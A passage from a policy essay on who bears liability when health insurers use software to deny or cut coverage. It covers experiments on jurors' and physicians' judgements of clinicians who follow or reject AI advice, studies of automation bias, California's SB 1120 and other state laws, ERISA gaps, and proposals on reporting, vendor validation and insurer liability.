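Jurors judged radiologists most harshly when the radiologists had disagreed with an AI that was right. When the AI had made the same mistake, jurors judged the radiologists about as harshly as if they had used no AI. Jurors who were told the AI's error rate judged the radiologists less harshly, especially in the brain bleed case.

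The same research group later tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who had overlooked a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. 74.7% sided with the patient if the radiologist had looked at the scan only after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% if he had interpreted it first without the AI and then again with it. The mistake and its result were the same in both cases. According to AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, reading twice may not help when the AI misses the abnormality.

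None of these experiments directly tests the liability sink argument. Participants judged only the doctor, so they couldn't say how much of the blame belonged to the hospital or the developer. A better test would ask jurors to divide the blame among everyone involved, then compare the doctor's share with and without software.

The experiments are also a poor guide to how jurors would see an insurer's refusal, because the hospital in the ovarian cancer case had adopted the AI to help treat its patients. Jurors might treat an insurer's predicted discharge date as expert advice that a treating doctor could reasonably follow, or they might see it as the insurer's way of saving money and blame the doctor for giving in.

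The 2023 experiment included 248 German physicians, whose ratings may be a better guide than the public's to how a medical board would judge a reviewing physician. They were more lenient than the public, but they also rated doctors higher for accepting standard advice (6.03) than for rejecting it (5.31). If board members thought the same way about coverage, a reviewing physician could protect herself by agreeing with the software. She might also protect herself by writing down her own decision before seeing the software's result, which would show whether she changed her mind.

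### Automation bias among clinicians

Automation bias matters mainly for the reviewing physician, because treating clinicians who never see an insurer's prediction can't defer to it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, takes its clearest estimate of the bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

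Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Suppose an insurer's software makes a wrong suggestion in 50 of 1,000 files. Reviewers as accurate as the very experienced radiologists would miss about 27 of those errors, and reviewers as accurate as the inexperienced ones would miss about 40.

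Other studies have similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice helped a great deal, but wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate than they had been without AI. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians trusted the AI agent when it was wrong in 23.9% of cases and distrusted it when it was right in 4.6%. The study counted physicians as trusting the agent if they ranked its answer first, which is a weaker commitment than acting on it.

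The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when each correction took extra work. An insurer could create the same problem if a reviewing physician could deny a request with one click but had to write an explanation to approve it.

Doctors don't always defer to AI in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who didn't. The notes were almost impossible to tell apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions. But the comparison doesn't show how often they would have caught a serious mistake by the chatbot.

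All these studies concern diagnosis or treatment. Insurance reviewers could be less prone to the bias because they can check a suggestion against written criteria, or more prone because many have little time and work for a company that benefits from denials. Their errors may also differ in direction. Reviewing physicians mostly see requests that software didn't approve, so if they defer to the software, they will wrongly deny more requests than they wrongly approve. The Stanford researchers quoted by Becker's say no study has compared denials, or wrongful denials, with and without AI.

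### Who pays and who should answer

One objection to the argument is that clinicians seldom pay damages themselves. In Britain the NHS pays for its employees' negligence, and American doctors usually have malpractice insurance through their employer or their own policy. Doctors are therefore unlikely to lose their homes over an algorithm's mistake.

Lawton and colleagues reply that the employer pays only after a finding that the clinician was at fault. A claim can distress even a doctor who pays nothing, and Lawton and colleagues cite research linking involvement in patient harm to depression and suicide. When American malpractice insurers make a payment on a doctor's behalf, they must report it to a federal database that hospitals consult. A physician's own malpractice policy may not cover reviews she does for an insurer.

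It is also reasonable to expect professionals to answer for what they sign. If reviewing physicians faced no consequences for approving a bad denial, they would have less reason to read the file, and requiring their signature would protect patients less. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that clinicians should remain legally accountable for their decisions, but that those who design, approve and endorse AI systems should share the burden of justifying them. Her subject is English negligence law, but the same division would work for coverage. Reviewing physicians could answer for whether they read the file, and insurers for whether the physicians had enough time and information.

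Berz also argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information about an AI system within its control. If American courts took that approach, an insurer that kept no record of what its software showed a reviewer couldn't use the missing record to shift blame onto her. The approach wouldn't help when a court has allowed the insurer to withhold the information, as happened with nH Predict's code.

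The lawsuits so far over UnitedHealth's and Cigna's software don't support the prediction that doctors will take the blame, since none names a doctor as a defendant. However, these are class actions about what the insurers promised or how they ran their plans. A patient who blames a doctor for an unsafe discharge would bring an ordinary malpractice suit, which might never mention the software behind the insurer's refusal. The class actions therefore provide little evidence of how often treating doctors pay malpractice claims after such refusals.

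### The Medical Protection Society's warning

British doctors' organisations think the problem is urgent. The Medical Protection Society is a member-owned organisation that supports more than 300,000 health professionals, including when patients make claims against them. Its *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) warns that doctors could be "held wholly liable" for following a wrong AI suggestion. It argues that they could also face a claim for rejecting advice that turns out to be right.

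The report gives two hypothetical cases. In one, a family doctor follows an AI system's advice to raise a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and a week later the patient needs surgery for internal bleeding. In the other, a radiologist misses lung cancer after an AI system finds nothing wrong with the X-ray. Medical Protection thinks the developer should share the liability in both cases.

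These cases show how a claim could arise, but they don't show how often courts will treat doctors unfairly. The family doctor could have checked the recommended dose against the blood tests, so some liability seems fair. Medical Protection also has an interest in the outcome, because its members benefit if developers pay more. But it is right that a lack of cases proves little this early, since negligence claims can take years to appear. The Royal Australasian College of Physicians gave a similar warning in *Doctors left exposed as AI outpaces legal protections* (2026).

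The British health department welcomed the report and said that NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, was drafting guidance on liability, according to Healthcare Management's *Clinicians 'unfairly exposed' to costly AI negligence claims*. In a more critical reply, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, Phillips (2026) argues that negligence law is flexible enough to hold liable a hospital that deployed AI carelessly or a manufacturer that exaggerated what its product could do. Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which examines how English law applies to new technology, was also optimistic about existing law in a draft statement.

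Phillips answers the claim that only the doctor can be liable, but not the claim that the doctor is the easiest person to sue. A patient could in principle prove that a hospital chose its software badly, but proving that a doctor prescribed the wrong dose would still be cheaper. Phillips acknowledges that there is no body of case law on medical AI, so doctors and manufacturers can't yet know what standard courts will hold them to.

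### Product liability, risk pooling and AI that informs

Medical Protection wants Britain to treat AI systems as products and make their suppliers strictly liable for defects, so patients wouldn't have to prove negligence. The European Union has already adopted such a law, which member states must put into effect by December 2026. It covers software, forbids contracts that exclude a supplier's liability, and lets courts presume a defect when proof would be excessively difficult.

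Britain may adopt similar rules. In October 2026 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, opened a consultation on the subject. Its *Product liability* page says the proposals would count software and AI systems as products and allow a product to be presumed defective in exceptionally difficult cases. The Commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027.

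Even if the United States adopted such rules, they would probably do little for patients who lose insurance coverage. Their complaint is that the insurer refused to pay, and an insurer can wrongly refuse even when its software works as designed or when it uses no software. Changing ERISA and the Medicare Act so that patients could recover from insurers for their injuries would address the problem more directly. It would also help treating doctors, who would no longer be the only people a patient could sue.

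Lawton and colleagues discuss a second remedy, risk pooling, which Smith and Fotheringham had proposed. Clinicians and software companies would pay into an insurance scheme that compensates patients for harm involving AI, so a doctor wouldn't have to bear the whole loss. For coverage decisions, charging insurers and their software vendors would be fairer than charging the treating doctors, who have no say in the tools. Contributions would also need to rise with a company's record of wrongful denials. Otherwise careful insurers would subsidize careless ones, and no insurer would save money by improving its reviews.

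The third remedy is to change what the software tells the doctor. A program that would have recommended insulin could instead predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests or risk of a heart attack, and leave the doctor and patient to decide. Lawton and colleagues think doctors should be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions they understand and really control, though they don't claim that this change would remove the liability. But more information doesn't fully protect against automation bias. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations for an AI's answer don't consistently reduce the bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers.

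nH Predict shows why this remedy may not be enough in insurance. By UnitedHealth's account, it already informs staff instead of deciding, but naviHealth also set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days. A prediction can work much like an instruction if the employer measures its staff against it.

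## Laws that require a clinician to make the denial

Lawmakers worried about denials by algorithm have mostly responded by requiring a clinician to make the decision. Nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026, according to Digital Health Insights, which cites KFF. California's SB 1120, an early example, took effect in January 2025. The senator who wrote it summed up its message as "We don't want algorithms used to deny care", Pluribus News reported. Nobody sent the legislature written opposition, so insurers may not have expected the law to change much.

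### What SB 1120 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) applies to health plans and insurers that the state regulates, and to companies that review care for them. Software that reviews medical necessity must take account of the patient's medical history and the circumstances that the treating clinician describes. It can't rely solely on data about a group of patients, and it may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do that, and they must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's circumstances. Regulators can inspect the software, and the insurer must periodically review how well it performs.

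The law covers any "algorithm, or other software tool" as well as AI, so Cigna's argument that PxDx is not an algorithm would not help the company.

Even before SB 1120, California allowed only licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary, and patients suing Cigna rely on that rule. If their account of PxDx is right, the rule didn't stop Cigna from denying claims that no doctor had really reviewed. SB 1120 is stricter because it specifies what the clinician must consider, including the patient's history, which a doctor who sees only two codes can't consider. But the law requires this only "as applicable", and an insurer could argue that a patient's history doesn't apply to a routine test.

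Other parts of SB 1120 are hard to interpret. The law forbids software to rely "solely" on group data. nH Predict bases its estimates on past patients, but it selects them by matching details of the individual case, so it may satisfy this rule. The law also forbids software to "directly or indirectly cause harm" to a patient, but it does not define harm or explain how a regulator should trace it to the software.

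### Penalties and enforcement

The Department of Managed Health Care, the main regulator, can fine a plan for each failure to comply, and a wilful violation by a plan it regulates is a crime. The law sets no amount for these fines and gives patients no separate right to sue. InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to curtail health insurers' claim denials, with mixed results* points out that large insurers can easily absorb state fines. The fines would be harder to absorb if a regulator counted every improper denial as a separate failure. For example, fines of $1,000 for each of 10,000 denials would total $10 million.

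The California Department of Managed Health Care first required plans to explain how they and their contractors use software, affirm that they meet each requirement, and file their updated policies, according to its *Newly Enacted Statutes Impacting Health Plans (2024 Legislative Session)* (2024). An insurer can affirm that clinicians make its denials without showing how long the clinicians spend on each one.

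The department also checks compliance during its routine surveys of each plan, which it conducts every three years, according to its presentation *DMHC CADP Conference July 2026*. A plan last surveyed just before SB 1120 took effect might not be surveyed again until late 2027. Neither of California's two insurance regulators appears to have announced a penalty under the law's software provisions.

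The second regulator, the California Department of Insurance, oversees a much smaller share of the market. Its guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), mostly restates the law, but adds that federal civil rights rules apply to these tools when an insurer receives federal money. Such an insurer must keep checking whether its software might discriminate by race, sex, age or disability.

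### Medicare Advantage and other states

The federal rules for Medicare Advantage impose similar duties, but CMS's February 2024 guidance is more specific about nursing care. An insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end coverage based on that prediction alone and must first reassess the patient's condition. This requirement addresses the main accusation against UnitedHealth more directly than anything in SB 1120, but it doesn't stop an insurer from using the prediction to choose when to reassess.

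State laws differ in what they require of clinicians and insurers. The table draws on KFF's survey and on the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026).

| State | Distinctive requirement |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Only a "clinical peer" may deny care as unnecessary, and an automated process can't be the sole basis |
| Arizona | A health care provider must independently review a request or claim before the insurer denies it |
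| Texas | The insurance commissioner may inspect an automated system at any time |
| Utah | Insurers must disclose their use of AI to the public, the regulator, their network's clinicians and every member |

Illinois's rule addresses reviewers who lack the relevant expertise, as in *Wickline*, where a general surgeon judged a vascular case. But a ban on using software as the "sole" basis for a denial is weak, because an insurer can argue that a doctor's click is a second basis.

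Arizona's 2025 law comes closest to addressing automation bias because it requires independent review, and a reviewer who simply accepts a suggestion hasn't done that. The law also covers claims, so it applies to bulk denials made after care. However, it is difficult to prove what a reviewer did.

Patients may learn little from Utah's disclosures. Most insurers use AI for something, so most members would get the notice whether or not software affected their own care. A notice in the denial letter would be more useful, as Cigna's PxDx letters showed when the court had to work out which patients' claims had gone through the process.

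### Which plans these laws reach

A patient's protection still depends on the kind of coverage she has.

| Coverage | Rule on who may deny care | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Individual plans and employer plans bought from an insurer | State law, if the state has one | State regulator |
| Self-funded private employer plans | No specific AI rule; ERISA requires a "full and fair" review | US Labor Department |
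| Medicare Advantage | A health care professional must review denials based on necessity | CMS |
| Medicaid managed care | "An individual" with appropriate expertise | The state and CMS |

Traditional Medicare's WISeR trial also requires a clinician to review each refusal. California's SB 1120 covers plans in Medi-Cal, the state's Medicaid programme, only if the federal government approves. The state had not obtained that approval by December 2024.

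The largest gap is in self-funded employer plans, where KFF expects ERISA to override state AI laws on claims review. ERISA itself still offers some protection, even without a law about AI. The Labor Department sued a large plan administrator for automatically denying claims in bulk without judging medical necessity in each case, and the settlement set up a fund to compensate patients. Enforcement in that case depended on a federal agency's willingness to sue.

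Employers could also close part of the gap through their contracts. In September 2026 Connecticut announced rules on AI for its state employees' health plans, and its comptroller wants legislators to adopt similar rules for all plans the state regulates (Golvala 2026, *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans*). A private employer could put the same terms into its contract with the company that runs its plan. Relying on insurers' own promises is riskier, because some insurers declined to sign this year's update to the industry's 2025 pledge (Sausser and Rayasam 2026, *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*).

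### Federal moves against state AI laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to restrict state regulation of AI and create a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. The administration later asked Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws but keep general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported in June that the White House and Congress were negotiating a deal but had no bill text. Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) reported that a federal proposal in July singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, which the state had already repealed.

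None of this has cancelled SB 1120 or similar laws elsewhere. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override state law, though the threat of a federal lawsuit puts pressure on states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC makes a similar argument. The Program and EPIC both favour regulation, but they are right that an executive order is not a statute. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states have kept passing AI laws.

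Congress could override these laws, but state insurance laws would probably be harder to override than most state laws. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute doesn't override a state's insurance law unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. California's older rule that only a licensed professional may deny care would be safer than newer rules because it doesn't mention software. The provisions most at risk are those that apply only to AI, such as a regulator's power to inspect it.

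### What a clinician's signature can't guarantee

Requiring a clinician to make the denial stops an insurer from letting software deny care on its own. In the best case, the clinician notices that the software has missed something and approves the care. But she can do that only if she has the records, enough time to read them, and no reason to fear disagreeing with the software.

SB 1120 covers the information behind a decision fairly well, since it lists what the reviewer must consider. It sets deadlines for the insurer's answer but no minimum time for a review and no limit on a reviewer's caseload, so an insurer can meet the deadlines by giving each reviewer more files. The law's software provisions also don't protect a reviewer whose employer penalises her for approving too much.

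The law makes it easier to find someone to blame for a denial. When a plan denies a request in writing, it must give the treating clinician the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, so the clinician can call that person. But the letter doesn't have to name the executive who set the reviewer's caseload or chose the software. The law partly corrects this by requiring the plan's medical director to ensure that the review process is lawful. The director may also have little control over staffing, but probably has more than the doctor who signed the denial.

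A less noticed rule in the same section of California law applies when a health plan decides during treatment to stop covering care. The care may not end until the treating clinician has agreed to a suitable care plan. On paper, this gives her more control than a right to appeal would. It also makes her partly responsible for the care plan, so if she agrees to one she thinks is unsafe, a patient's lawyer could use her agreement against her, much as the *Wickline* opinion suggests.

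### Why software may still approve care

Most of these laws let software approve requests, because a mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money, whereas a mistaken denial can leave the patient without treatment. Automatic approval is also faster and gives reviewers more time for difficult cases. SB 1120 is slightly ambiguous, since one sentence reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a clinician. But the Department of Managed Health Care applies that requirement to denials, delays and modifications, so software can still approve requests.

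Even when a clinician must make every denial, software can affect how many patients are wrongly denied by selecting which cases clinicians review. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients all qualify for care. Software approves 800 in the first group and 200 in the second, and clinicians review the remaining cases and wrongly deny 5% of them. The first group gets 10 wrongful denials and the second gets 40, all made by clinicians. CVS's planners similarly suggested automatically approving a much smaller share of post-acute admissions than of admissions overall.

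SB 1120 forbids software to "delay" care, and a request that waits for a reviewer takes longer than one approved at once. Regulators seem unlikely to call that wait a delay, because insurers could then hardly use automatic approval at all. The ban on discrimination might help if the patients whose requests wait were mainly disabled people or members of one race. It would do less for patients who have only their need for expensive care in common.

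The laws also tend to cover only judgements of medical necessity. KFF notes that they don't necessarily apply when an insurer refuses a claim because the plan excludes the service. Three of the six patients in the Cigna suit had lost coverage for non-medical reasons. Software could issue denials like these without a clinician, even if the underlying error had nothing to do with the patient.

### Publishing denial rates

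The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 682, a bill that would have required insurers to publish how often they approve and deny each kind of request. Insurers would also have had to report how many contested claims they denied after AI had processed or reviewed them, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 682 (Health Care Coverage Reporting 2025)*. Patients could have used these figures to compare insurers, and regulators could have used them to look for sudden increases in denials.

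California's AB 682 passed by large majorities, but the governor vetoed it, according to the legislature's official analysis, *AB 682 (Ortega)* (2025). He argued that it duplicated and conflicted with SB 306, which he had just signed. Insurers' associations had objected to the cost of collecting the data. The main regulator estimated that its own costs, separate from insurers' costs, would be about $3.4 million a year, or about 11 cents for each of the 30.2 million people whose plans it oversees.

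SB 306 requires insurers to report approval rates for each service to regulators, who will use them to exempt some services from prior authorisation. The California Department of Managed Health Care's *Compliance with Senate Bill 306 (2025)* (2026) began the first collection in August 2026. The department may also request other statistics, which could include separate figures for each software tool.

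Those figures would need careful design. Under AB 682, an insurer that ran every claim through AI would have reported all its contested denials as involving AI, so the count would not have shown the software's effect. Monthly denial rates before and after an insurer introduced a tool would be more informative. Overturn rates would be misleading. In 2023, 72% of appeals to California's main regulator ended in a reversal, but those were only the cases that patients had chosen to pursue.

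### Recording reviews and limiting reviewers' pay

Researchers at Stanford have criticised insurers for not disclosing how long people spend on the files they deny. A log of review times, and of how often reviewers disagree with the software, would address that criticism. It would also have revealed Cigna's bulk denials without a leaked spreadsheet. Regulators could start with the average time available per case. UnitedHealth has disclosed how many medical directors it has for post-acute care, so regulators could make a rough estimate if they knew how many cases those directors decide.

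The main objection to these measures is that they are easy to misread or manipulate. A doctor can leave a file open while doing something else, and a quick denial may be correct. A reviewer who agrees with the software 99% of the time may be careless, or the software may be very good. An insurer could test which is true by occasionally giving reviewers old files with suggestions it knows are wrong and counting how many errors they catch. Regulators should publish results for the company and not for each doctor, because the log could otherwise become another way to blame reviewers for a caseload they didn't choose.

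Federal rules for private coverage under the Affordable Care Act already forbid plans to hire, pay, promote or dismiss reviewers according to how likely they are to support a denial, but these rules don't cover Medicare Advantage. Extending them to Medicare Advantage would help, especially if they also covered care coordinators and indirect targets, such as naviHealth's length-of-stay targets. Insurers could reasonably object that they need to measure staff performance, but they could measure accuracy by having other clinicians re-read a sample of files. A ban wouldn't remove the financial interest that insurers and WISeR's contractors have in denials.

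### Testing software before insurers use it

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor, proposes regulating coverage algorithms roughly as the US government regulates high-risk medical devices. Monahan (2026) reviews the proposal in *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials*. Specialist state offices would require vendors to validate their software before any insurer used it, then monitor its results. Vendors would have to disclose enough information to support appeals, and patients could sue to enforce the rules.

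Oliva puts these duties on vendors partly to avoid ERISA. States can regulate products that employer plans buy, so ERISA might not preempt a law about software even though it would preempt one about claims review. Monahan reports that Oliva acknowledges courts could disagree. Oliva argues that even then, the law would apply to every other kind of plan, including Medicare Advantage. Its application to Medicare Advantage is doubtful, because federal law overrides most state rules for those plans, and insurers would probably argue that it also overrides rules about the software they use.

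The proposal may also be more exposed to federal action against state AI laws. If a state regulates the software as a product, its rule may apply to self-funded plans, but it becomes the kind of AI law the administration wants to remove. A state that presents its rule as insurance regulation has a better defence against a general AI statute but can't apply the rule to self-funded plans.

Vendors might object that validation would discourage innovation, but Oliva answers that the law should discourage clinically unsound tools. A more serious problem is that validation tests the software, while much of the harm may come from how an insurer uses it. nH Predict could pass an accuracy test and still lead to early discharges if managers turned its predictions into targets. Duties on vendors might also not cover tools that insurers build themselves, such as PxDx, unless the law treated those insurers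 as vendors.

### Making insurers pay for injuries

Proposals to let patients recover damages from insurers predate SB 1120. In 2001 the House and the Senate each passed a bill to expand patients' right to sue their health plans, but the two chambers never agreed on a final version. In 2004 Justice Ginsburg urged Congress and the Supreme Court to reconsider ERISA's limits on damages. SB 1120 doesn't address such damages. Under one of its clauses, the law doesn't make a plan a "health care provider" under other laws, including those that cap malpractice damages. An insurer therefore can't use SB 1120 to claim the protection those caps give doctors, but the clause gives patients no basis for suing the insurer.

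In the earlier example, refusing four hospital days saved the insurer $12,000 and led to a $900,000 injury. If liability made the insurer pay for every such injury, a negligent refusal would on average cost more than it saved whenever the chance of injury exceeded 1.3%. If only one injured patient in ten sued and won, the threshold would be 13%, so liability would do little to deter refusals that carried a small risk.

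The usual objection is that premiums would rise, because insurers would pay damages and might also approve doubtful care to avoid lawsuits. Limiting liability to negligent refusals would reduce this problem but not remove it. Liability would give insurers a financial reason to allow reviewers enough time, check their software and listen when a treating doctor warns that a patient isn't ready to leave.
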